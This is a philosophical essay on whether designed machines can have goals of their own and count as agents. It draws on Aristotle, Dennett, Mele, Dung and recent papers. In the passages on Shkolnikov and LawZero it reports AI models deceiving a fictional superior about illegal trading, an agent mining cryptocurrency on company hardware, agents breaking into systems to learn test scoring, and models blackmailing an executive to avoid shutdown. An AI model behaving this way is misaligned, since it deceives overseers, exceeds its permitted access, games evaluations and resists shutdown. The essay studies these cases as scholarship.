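### Aristotle on beds and plants

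In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle held that natural things have within them a source of movement and rest. He counted animals, plants and simple bodies such as earth and fire as natural, and he took "movement" to include growth. A bed has no such source of its own. It falls when dropped, but so would any piece of wood. Aristotle borrowed an example from the sophist Antiphon, who said that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the result would be wood, not another bed.

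The source also has to belong to the thing in the right way. A doctor who cures herself contains the source of her own recovery, but only because the patient happens to know medicine. A robot vacuum cleaner, unlike a bed, moves itself around a room, so an Aristotelian who wants to class it with beds must argue from the origin of its power of movement, which came from a builder, rather than from where that power is now.

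*On the Soul* adds that a soul is the form of a living body, roughly the organisation and abilities that make it a living thing of its kind. If an eye were an animal, Aristotle wrote, sight would be its soul. An axe has no soul because it is not a natural body with its own source of movement and rest. Plants do have souls, of the simplest kind, because they feed, grow and reproduce.

A botanist can confirm that an oak has a soul in this sense without attributing thoughts to it. A distinction based only on this simplest kind of soul would therefore attribute no mind to anything and would meet the strong requirement. But it would be close to the distinction between living and non-living things, and it would group oaks with people. Requiring the kinds of soul that Aristotle gave to animals or human beings would bring back perception or thought.

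In Facal's report, Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people use AI, uses Aristotle's contrast to suggest that natural beings have an internal source of purpose, whereas artefacts get their purposes from someone else. An acorn grows into an oak whether or not anyone wants timber, but a saw is for cutting only because people use it to cut things. She also says that human judgment is something a person can justify and defend. This second requirement is much more demanding, since an oak has an internal source of purpose but cannot justify or defend anything.

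### The argument from design

The modern argument has three premises:

1. A machine's designer fixes its purposes.
2. If someone else has fixed a system's purposes, they are not its own.
3. An agent acts for purposes of its own.

It follows that no machine is an agent. Most of the difficulty is in the second premise, which people often leave out because it sounds obvious.

Cossette-Lefebvre comes closest to defending the whole argument. He says that agency in the philosophical sense involves interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness, and that AI agents have the first two but are not self-directed, because people assign their goals. He discusses an episode in which GPT-4, a language model, got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it, and argues that such sophisticated behaviour does not settle whether the system is an agent.

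Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, likewise argue that current systems are not genuine agents, since these systems optimise objectives that people specified in advance. They contrast them with a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive, and describe agents as pursuing "self-defined objectives". But a bacterium did not define survival as its objective any more than a program defined its reward. If "self-defined" means only that the objective concerns the system's own survival, the argument is about self-maintenance, and it doesn't matter that someone set the machine's objective beforehand.

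In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Her main example is software that monitors a person's mental health. The software may learn for itself which remarks are warning signs. It may also overestimate the risk of self-harm in uncertain cases, which makes sense because its designers want people to seek help. The software can set itself sub-goals, but in Popa's view the overall goal belongs to the designers. She would say the same about artificial organisms that reproduced, since scientists might have given them this ability only because it was cheaper than building every generation themselves.

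Popa still grants such systems minimal agency, but holds that only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, act for their own goals. She takes her conditions for minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, although they also required an agent's norms to come from the agent itself, and she denies that a machine's do. Her position is coherent without their support. A horse that pulls a plough is acting, although only the farmer wants the field ploughed. Defenders of the design argument can reply that the horse has other goals, such as avoiding the whip, while a machine has only the goals people gave it. So we need to know whether a goal that came from someone else can become an agent's own.

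### Who sets human goals?

At the symposium, Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, since biology and socialisation shape us too. Nobody decides to like sweet food or to fear heights. If the second premise covers every outside influence, people have few or perhaps no purposes of their own.

Limiting the premise to intentional influences would exclude natural selection, which intends nothing, but people and animals also act on goals that others meant them to have. A girl may love the violin because her parents carefully arranged it, but she is still the one who plays. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep, and a collie circling a flock is acting as clearly as a wolf circling a deer.

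Formosa and colleagues themselves say that AI systems resemble people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. This is a good comparison for discussing full autonomy, as they do, but it does not help to show that machines don't act. A woman whose parents taught her that she must always obey her husband may lack autonomy, but she is acting when she cooks his dinner.

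Dennett's example of a robot that protects a sleeper until the twenty-fifth century was meant to show that our relationship to our genes is similar to the robot's relationship to the sleeper. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled that philosophers had dismissed this suggestion as too radical, which surprised him because the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

But our goals often do not serve our genes. A woman who uses contraception because she wants to sail around the world is not mistaken about her goals, though having children would do more to spread her genes. Dennett imagined that the robot's goals might change too, if another robot persuaded it to put some other project ahead of protecting the sleeper. The sleeper would certainly not share the new goal, and the sleeper's purpose would still explain why the robot existed but not what it was now trying to do.

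### Berkich's toy car

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) describes the sceptic as puzzled by how an artefact could act of its own accord if its design completely determines its purpose and function. He illustrates the picture of machines behind this puzzle by recalling a wind-up toy car with a set of notched disks. Each disk works a lever that steers the car, so whoever cuts the notches decides the route.

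Berkich then supposes that the car can cut new notches to avoid obstacles it detects, or adjust its notches depending on whether it is getting closer to a destination. It could also start with many disks, discard those that leave it stuck and make altered copies of the rest. Finally, a disk could produce further disks using what the car had detected along the way. Real programs do all these things, and Berkich thinks that in the last two cases there is, in a real sense, no programmer. He also describes the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which were told by mission control where to go but made their own maps and compared possible routes. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort".

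These examples refute the claim that a designer determines everything a machine does. They are less effective against the first premise, which concerns purposes. Someone decided that the car should approach its destination or avoid getting stuck, and mission control chose the rovers' destination. A defender of the design argument can accept that the rovers found their own way but still deny that they had any purpose of their own.

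Berkich's main target was a different argument, made by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker in 1981. She argued that computers cannot act because agents must be able to form intentions, and forming an intention requires thinking of oneself in the first person, as in "I shall do this". Berkich replies that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would probably be too slow to survive. Baker later allowed that a dog can reason about where it buried a bone without any concept of itself. She also came to think that being made for a purpose does not make artefacts defective as objects, and that technology was blurring the line between artefacts and natural things, for example with computer programs that mutate, reproduce and compete.

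### The designed zygote

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele imagined a goddess, Diana, in a universe where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which zygote (fertilised egg) would lead to it, and combines atoms to make it inside a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, a thoughtful man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he considers his options and takes the one he judges best, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

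Mele used the story to raise a problem about free will. If Ernie is not free because of how Diana made him, it is hard to see how anyone in that universe could be free, since the atoms in an ordinary zygote determine its future just as completely. Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is free or responsible, but he acts either way. If Diana wanted him to sell his house, he finds a buyer, signs the contract and hands over the keys. He sells it for his own reasons, even though Diana fixed his behaviour more completely than any engineer has ever fixed a program's.

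Someone might answer that Ernie acts because he is alive or conscious. That may be right, but then a machine would fail to act because it lacked life or consciousness, and whether it had a designer would be irrelevant.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, also separates the effects of design on responsibility from its effects on agency. Gudmunsen holds that designed systems are generally not autonomous, and so not responsible for what they do, though some special kinds of design might produce autonomous ones. Gudmunsen considers evolving artificial agents a more promising way to make them autonomous. But a system can be an agent without being autonomous, as long as it interacts systematically with its surroundings and has states that work as representations and motives.

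### Origin, control and revision

When we call a goal someone's own, we may mean that it began with her, that it guides what she does now, or that she could give it up if she saw reason to. The goals of adult humans often meet all three conditions, but a goal can meet some and not others.

| System and goal | Where did the goal come from? | Does it guide behaviour now? | Can the system revise it? |
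|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat keeping a room warm | A person chose the setting | Yes | No |
| Bacterium reaching food | Natural selection | Yes | No |
| Game-playing program getting a high score | A researcher chose the reward | Yes, if training worked | No |
| Collie herding sheep | Breeders and a trainer | Yes | To some extent |
| Language-model agent repairing software | Its training and a user's request | Usually | To some extent |
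| Ernie selling his house | Diana's choice of zygote | Yes | Yes, in the ordinary sense |

If "own" refers to a goal's origin, the first two premises of the design argument are plausible for many machines, but the third is false because Ernie and the collie act. If "own" refers to present control, the third premise is plausible, but the second is false because someone else can give a system a goal that now guides it. If "own" means that the system can revise the goal, the third premise excludes the bacterium, and the second is false of Ernie. The argument seems convincing because we can change what we mean by "own" when we turn from machines to agents.

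In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) applies a similar distinction to language models that appear to deceive people. In an earlier experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager who received an illegal tip. It used the tip and then hid this from a fictional superior. Shkolnikov argues that the prompt supplied the role and the objective, so the experiment does not show that the aim to deceive originated with the model.

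Shkolnikov's test for present control compares two lies: denying an illegal trade the model made, which protects the profit, and falsely confessing to one it did not make, which brings no benefit. A model that favours the first lie but not the second is probably responding to the advantage of misleading someone, rather than just producing false sentences. However, Shkolnikov holds that even this would not show that the model is an agent in the deception, partly because the strategy might have come from training.

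An agent's goals can be its own even if someone else supplied them. A con artist who learned every trick from her uncle still deceives her victims. Someone who reads out a misleading script may not be deceiving anyone, because the effect on listeners may play no part in why she says the words. If she chose the script because it would mislead them, she would be deceiving them regardless of who wrote it.

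The ability to revise goals matters more for autonomy than where the goals came from. Formosa and colleagues refer to Harry Frankfurt's idea that an autonomous person can want to have, or not to have, a particular desire. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also want to be free of the craving. But she must judge the craving by something else she cares about, such as her health, and that concern came from somewhere too. Nobody could choose all her goals, because she would have no basis for choosing the first one.

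A language-model agent can make limited revisions of this kind. Suppose it is repairing a program and learns from a note that the change will disable a hospital's alarms. It may abandon the task and warn the user, because its training also gave it a tendency to avoid harm. People likewise often abandon a plan that conflicts with something their parents taught them.

### Aims that nobody assigned

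The first premise may not be true of every present machine. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay from the AI safety organisation LawZero, uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers did not specify. According to LawZero, training can give a language-model agent goals that are harder for developers to see than the task they assign it. Models learn from text written by people who have goals, including staying alive, and reward training then encourages the models to pursue goals consistently.

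LawZero cites a report in which researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside computer and was using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test, apparently to learn how its scoring worked.

Popa's view that a machine's goals belong to its designers is hard to apply here, because the designers did not want these results. She could reply that people set the ends and the agents found bad means to them. This is plausible for the agents in the test, since learning how the scoring works is a way to score well. It is less clear what assigned task the mining was meant to serve.

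But an unwanted result is not always an aim. A faulty program may fill a computer's memory even though nothing in it is directed at doing so. To show that an agent was aiming at cryptocurrency, we would have to check that it changed its methods when the old ones stopped producing any. LawZero also admits that some of the experiments it cites were artificial. In one, models controlling a fictional company's email blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down, but a Claude model stopped the blackmail when researchers told it to put ethical principles first.

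Even a clear case of a machine with a goal nobody gave it would not show that a goal's origin determines whether it is the machine's own. Two identical agents might mine cryptocurrency in the same way, one because its developers wanted money and the other because its training went wrong. On the design argument, the first machine's success would belong entirely to its developers, while the second might be a genuine agent. It would be strange if a machine could be a genuine agent only when its makers had made a mistake.

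### Agency as an arrangement

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject an assumption that both sides of this dispute share, that agency belongs to individual systems. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social situations, so it can vary with the observer and the setting. They draw on the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling behaviour, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers whether others praise or blame the behaviour, and whether they think someone has a right or a duty to do it.

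Timaite and Castelle compare a person walking, a person driving a car and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company built. The walker controls her own steps and answers for them. In the self-driving car, the person, the vehicle and the company share control, and people argue about who should answer for an accident. *Extended human agency* (Noller, 2024) similarly treats AI as an extension of human agency rather than a separate subject.

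Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from the 1990s and found that all six included some flexibility, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any accountability. They conclude that people talk a great deal about AI agents, but that these systems have little agency in the relational sense. To show what is missing, they ask whether you would give an AI agent a present and expect one in return.

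They are right that accountability depends on social arrangements, but it is less clear that acting does. A castaway who builds a raft is acting even if nobody will ever praise or blame her. Timaite and Castelle mention that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. Revoking it changed what the cars were allowed to do, but not how they would steer around a cyclist. Attributing agency is also something people do, so if all agency depended on attribution, we would need to explain what makes those people agents.

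They are partly motivated by a practical worry that if the public accepts machines as agents, companies will blame the machines for harm the companies caused. Popa's account suggests that we can prevent this without denying that machines act. She discusses a robot toy that learns to race around a flat and injures a child. Its designers wanted it to entertain, but they should also have made sure it was safe, so we can trace responsibility to them and to whoever approved the toy.

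## Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

A collie can revise its goals a little, and most adults can revise theirs much more. Learning, control and self-maintenance also vary in degree, so perhaps machines and genuine agents differ only in degree. According to Facal, Bergerot took this view of current AI systems, suggesting that they have agency-like capacities to varying degrees. To assess this view, we need to know what a difference in kind would be.

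### What makes a difference one of kind

Two things can differ in kind because one meets a condition that the other does not. A whole number is either even or odd, and 1,001 is no closer to being even than 3 is. In roughly the same way, AlexNet is not an agent to any degree on Butlin's account, because the effects of its outputs on its later inputs played no part in its training.

Other kinds are clusters of properties that occur together for a reason. Measles usually brings a fever, a cough and a rash because one virus causes them all, and a patient without the rash can still have measles. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, similarly describe agency as a cluster of seven capacities: representing the situation and the available behaviours, having goals, estimating the value of each behaviour, choosing, planning, learning from mistaken expectations, and doing all this without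 outside control. These belong together because each helps the others work. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map and a goal can estimate which corner is worth cleaning, and a wrong estimate can lead it to correct the map. Chai and Railton call the seven capacities a connected "functional kind", even though each comes in degrees.

A difference can also count as one of kind because adding more of what a system already has would never remove it. In the game with the key and the chest, a program with a discount of 0 never assigns the key any value, however many rounds it plays. Raising the discount does help, gradually. The key's value approaches ten times the discount, which is 0.5 for a discount of 0.05 and 2 for a discount of 0.2. Only in the second case will the program come to choose the key over a coin worth 1. So if someone says that no amount of extra computing power would turn a language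 model into an agent, we should also ask whether other changes would, such as training it on the results of its actions.

### Borderline cases

The doubtful status of a thermostat, or of a game-playing program halfway through its training, does not show that agents and non-agents differ only in degree. Slush is neither clearly water nor clearly ice, but water and ice still differ in kind, because the molecules form a lattice only in ice. If agency is a cluster of properties, we should expect some systems to have only half of them. A sharp line does not always mark a difference in kind either. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although people change little on that day.

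A better test of whether the seven capacities form a cluster is how many systems have about half of them. If most systems had nearly all of the capacities or nearly none, a few exceptions would not matter. But if engineers could build almost any mixture, the capacities would not belong together the way the symptoms of measles do, and we would learn more by listing what a system can do than by asking whether it is an agent.

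### Dung's five dimensions

Dung provides such a list. He describes a system by its position on five dimensions, which together make up its agency profile.

A system is minimally *goal-directed* if it tends to reach certain states from many different situations and to maintain them when disturbed. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, but a table does not. A highly goal-directed system must compare the outcomes of possible actions before it chooses, not just store a value for each action. Dung also speaks of preferences and wants, but he follows Dennett in treating these as patterns in behaviour.

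*Autonomy* begins with the ability to start one's own behaviour. Animals have this ability, whereas ChatGPT acts only when prompted. A system is more autonomous if its behaviour depends more on learning and less on what evolution or a designer built in. Cats are relatively autonomous by this measure because they acquire new preferences during their lives.

*Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without anyone else's help. A language model without tools has none, since a person has to act on the text it produces. A program that controls a video-game character has a little, because it affects only a virtual world. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy. It seems more natural to say that they are as much agents as before but have less power, so this dimension may partly measure a system's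 circumstances.

*Planning* concerns how far ahead a system can coordinate its decisions. Dung, following Butlin, requires the system to have learned that some outcomes help it reach others, so a hard-wired sequence of steps does not count as planning.

Finally, *intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons. Dung considers beliefs and reflection on one's reasons sufficient for it. A system has beliefs if it can combine its information with different goals, organise it in terms of things such as objects and properties, and correct it in light of new evidence. None of this is defined as requiring experience.

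Efficacy involves no mental terms. Autonomy, planning and minimal goal-directedness can also be described without them, provided that "learning" means a change that improves results and a "goal" is a state that the system tends to reach. The higher level of goal-directedness involves representations of outcomes, so it is non-mental only if some states with content are not mental. Intentionality is explicitly mental, so an account that leaves it out could meet the strong requirement. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) take this approach in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, classifying AI systems on eight dimensions without requiring any mental representations.

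### Comparing three systems

Dung gives no numerical scores, but we can use his definitions to score three of the test cases, with 0 for none, 1 for a low level and 2 for a high level. Several of these scores are debatable.

| Dimension | Bacterium | Game-playing program | Language-model agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 1: finds food and avoids harm | 1: stores a value for each move | 2: changes its method when told that an action has new effects |
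| Autonomy | 1: starts its own movements but learns little | 2: moves without prompting and has learned how to play | 1: has learned a great deal but waits for a task |
| Efficacy | 2: acts on the physical world unaided | 1: acts only within the game | 1: changes files, usually under supervision |
| Planning | 0: has not learned to use means to an end | 1: pursues later rewards within a game | 2: coordinates the many steps of a repair |
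| Intentionality | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1: people dispute whether it has beliefs |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |

According to Dung, one system has more agency than another, without qualification, if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, none of the three systems has more agency than another. The bacterium scores higher than both machines on efficacy but lower on planning, and the game-playing program scores higher than the language-model agent only on autonomy.

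The comparison between the program and the language-model agent depends on a rather fine distinction in autonomy. Someone has to start the program's game, just as someone has to instruct the agent, and the agent may work for hours after a single instruction. If we gave both the same score for autonomy, the agent would outrank the program, but we still could not rank the bacterium against either.

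Adding up the scores does not solve the problem, because the ranking depends on how the dimensions are weighted. The language-model agent comes first if every dimension has equal weight. But someone who cares mainly about independence might count only autonomy and efficacy. The language-model agent would then come last with 2, behind the bacterium and the game-playing program with 3 each.

Such results are common with five dimensions. Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness scores nothing on the other dimensions either. With three levels on each dimension, this leaves

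1 + 2 × 3⁴ = 163

possible profiles. In about 70% of the pairs we can form from them, each profile is higher than the other on at least one dimension. Real systems may not be spread evenly over these possibilities, but the calculation shows how rarely the rule has to produce a ranking.

A difference of degree is usually a difference on one scale, such as height. On Dung's account, a bacterium and a language-model agent do not differ in that way either. It may be neither true nor false that one is more of an agent than the other until we specify in what respect.

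### Levels of agency

The philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguishes three ordered levels of agency. In Facal's summary, minimal agency consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. Only minimal agency can be described without mental terms.

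Sebo thought we should look at the capacities that matter for a particular question instead of asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. For example, intentional and rational agency matter more to moral status and responsibility than minimal agency does. This is useful advice for ethics, but we can still ask whether a machine has even minimal agency.

In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) proposes a scale with separate steps between minimal and intentional agency. He argues that the standard theory, at the intentional end, excludes every current AI system, while Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions, at the minimal end, include them all, so neither account can distinguish a robot vacuum cleaner from a much more capable machine. His claim that the three conditions include every current system depends on a generous reading, in which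 a programmed goal counts as the system's own norm.

Longin suggests placing what Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly call a minimal theory of mind in the middle of the scale. A system with this ability can work out what another's movements are directed at and keep track of where the other last encountered an object. If someone moves a toy while a child is out of the room, the system can predict that the child will look in the old place, without attributing a belief to the child.

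This gives Longin an intermediate level that does not require full beliefs and desires. But it is not clear why keeping track of others should make a system more of an agent. A solitary animal that ate only plants might plan its journeys very well without needing to know what another animal was trying to do.

### Can something have a profile without being an agent?

Critics can argue that a machine with a high total on Dung's dimensions is still not an agent, just as a wax apple is not a fruit, even though it might score higher than many real apples for colour, shape and weight. If an agent has to maintain itself, for instance, then a machine that doesn't is not an agent, however well it plans.

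Symons and Abumusab argued that thresholds make it harder to understand how language models affect society, and that studying dimensions and degrees would be more fruitful. In reply, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, insist on a "categorical difference" between having some agent-like qualities and being an agent. They point out that treating something as an agent changes how we behave. If a cat starts to like pushing things off tables, its owners stop leaving mugs there. But people also move cables out of the way of a robot vacuum cleaner. A difference of degree can change our behaviour too, as when parents let an older child walk to school alone.

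Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a two-part threshold. First, a system's actions and goals must depend on its history, its repertoire of possible actions and its environment, and must affect these in turn. Second, the system must form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to get food by cracking things open with a stone may begin trying to crack any object it finds. In their view, single-celled organisms don't meet the threshold because their responses seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are, not on what each one has learned.

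Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also concluded that the language-model agents they examined were not yet genuine agents. One of these, Coscientist, used GPT-4 and four tools to carry out chemistry experiments, but its memory reset after each experiment. The characters in a simulated town called Smallville remembered what had happened to them, and changed their plans when another character invited them to a Valentine's party. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters could arguably be called genuine agents *within the simulation*. They suggested that a system that combined the two designs and could adapt its own tools might be an agent in the real world. A language-model agent that keeps notes from one task to the next and writes new tools for itself already comes close to this.

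Agency can have a threshold and still come in degrees, because a system can have more or less history and a more or less adaptable repertoire. Dung's account also has a threshold, since every other dimension depends on minimal goal-directedness. A robot that chose its movements entirely at random would therefore not be an agent. Someone who believes in a different necessary condition can use it in the same way, multiplying every score by 1 if a system meets the condition and by 0 if it does not, so that a system without it cannot get a high total.

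This answers the objection about the wax apple, but we still have to decide what the necessary condition is, and Dung does not seem to apply his own consistently. He denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because it does not keep seeking out any state and because attributing this goal to it would not help us predict it. However, assuming that a calculator will be right is a very good way to predict what it will display. Yet he says that we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by assuming that its goal is to predict text accurately. But it is hard to see what state a language model without tools seeks out or restores after a disturbance, so by his definition it probably does not have this goal either.

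Dung assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceptually possible, partly because an account that ruled them out could not explain how AI systems differ in agency. This is a reasonable way to choose terms for comparing machines, but the usefulness of the comparison is weak evidence that any of them acts, since meteorologists also compare storms in detail without supposing that storms act.

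### New minimum requirements

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that AI researchers use "agent" both for groups of language models that make medical decisions and for programs that learn to play hide-and-seek. Bent proposes calling a system an agent only if it has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursues adaptable goals through several steps, and maintains a representation of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. Simple chatbots don't meet these requirements, while language models with tools may or may not, depending on how developers have built them.

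Systems that pass receive one of three grades on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, consistency over time, learning and autonomy. A standard robot vacuum cleaner gets the lowest passing grade for interaction and goals, and the middle grade for consistency and autonomy.

Bent does not apply the minimum requirements entirely consistently. Bent excludes older expert systems partly because they cannot learn, although learning is not one of the three requirements. The vacuum cleaner passes even though it cannot improve through experience either. Bent deliberately speaks of "agenticness" instead of "agency" and does not claim that the systems that pass are agents in the philosophical sense. The proposal could help engineers understand one another without showing that a machine really acts.

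*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise separates whether a system is an agent from what form its agency takes. To count as an agent, a system must have each of five elements at least in part, and a system that merely reacts or optimises may not qualify. The paper calls this minimum "a floor, not a score", so a very good result on one element cannot make up for the absence of another.

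Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) sets a much higher standard for genuine digital agents. They must preserve themselves, start their own activity, keep their beliefs and intentions over time, respond to reasons and have a stable personality. Sekatskaya defines these conditions by functional role and does not require experience. For example, a system is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least some other situation, it could recognise a sufficient reason for acting differently and then act on it.

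Sekatskaya also says that agency comes in degrees, and places current language models in the middle of the spectrum. This is compatible with the account's five conditions, since a system can meet only some of them or meet them only partly. However, the account attributes beliefs and intentions to machines, so it fails even the weak requirement. It also seems better suited to persons than to agents in general. Someone with severe amnesia may keep few intentions from one hour to the next, but she is still acting when she makes tea.

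Sekatskaya's comparison between animals and language models is more helpful for deciding whether agency is a cluster of capacities. Any animal that can plan can also start moving of its own accord, because animals needed to find food and avoid predators long before any of them could reason. A language model can analyse an argument in detail and then do nothing until the next prompt. She concludes that evolution joined these capacities but that the concepts don't require them to go together.

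This is a problem for Sebo's levels, because a language model might be able to assess its own reasons, as rational agency requires, without having the autonomy that belongs to minimal agency. It also makes agency less likely to be a single cluster in machines, where developers can add planning, memory and tools separately. A biologist who discovers that an animal plans can safely infer that it also moves around and pursues goals without anyone's instructions, but an engineer can infer much less from discovering that a program plans.
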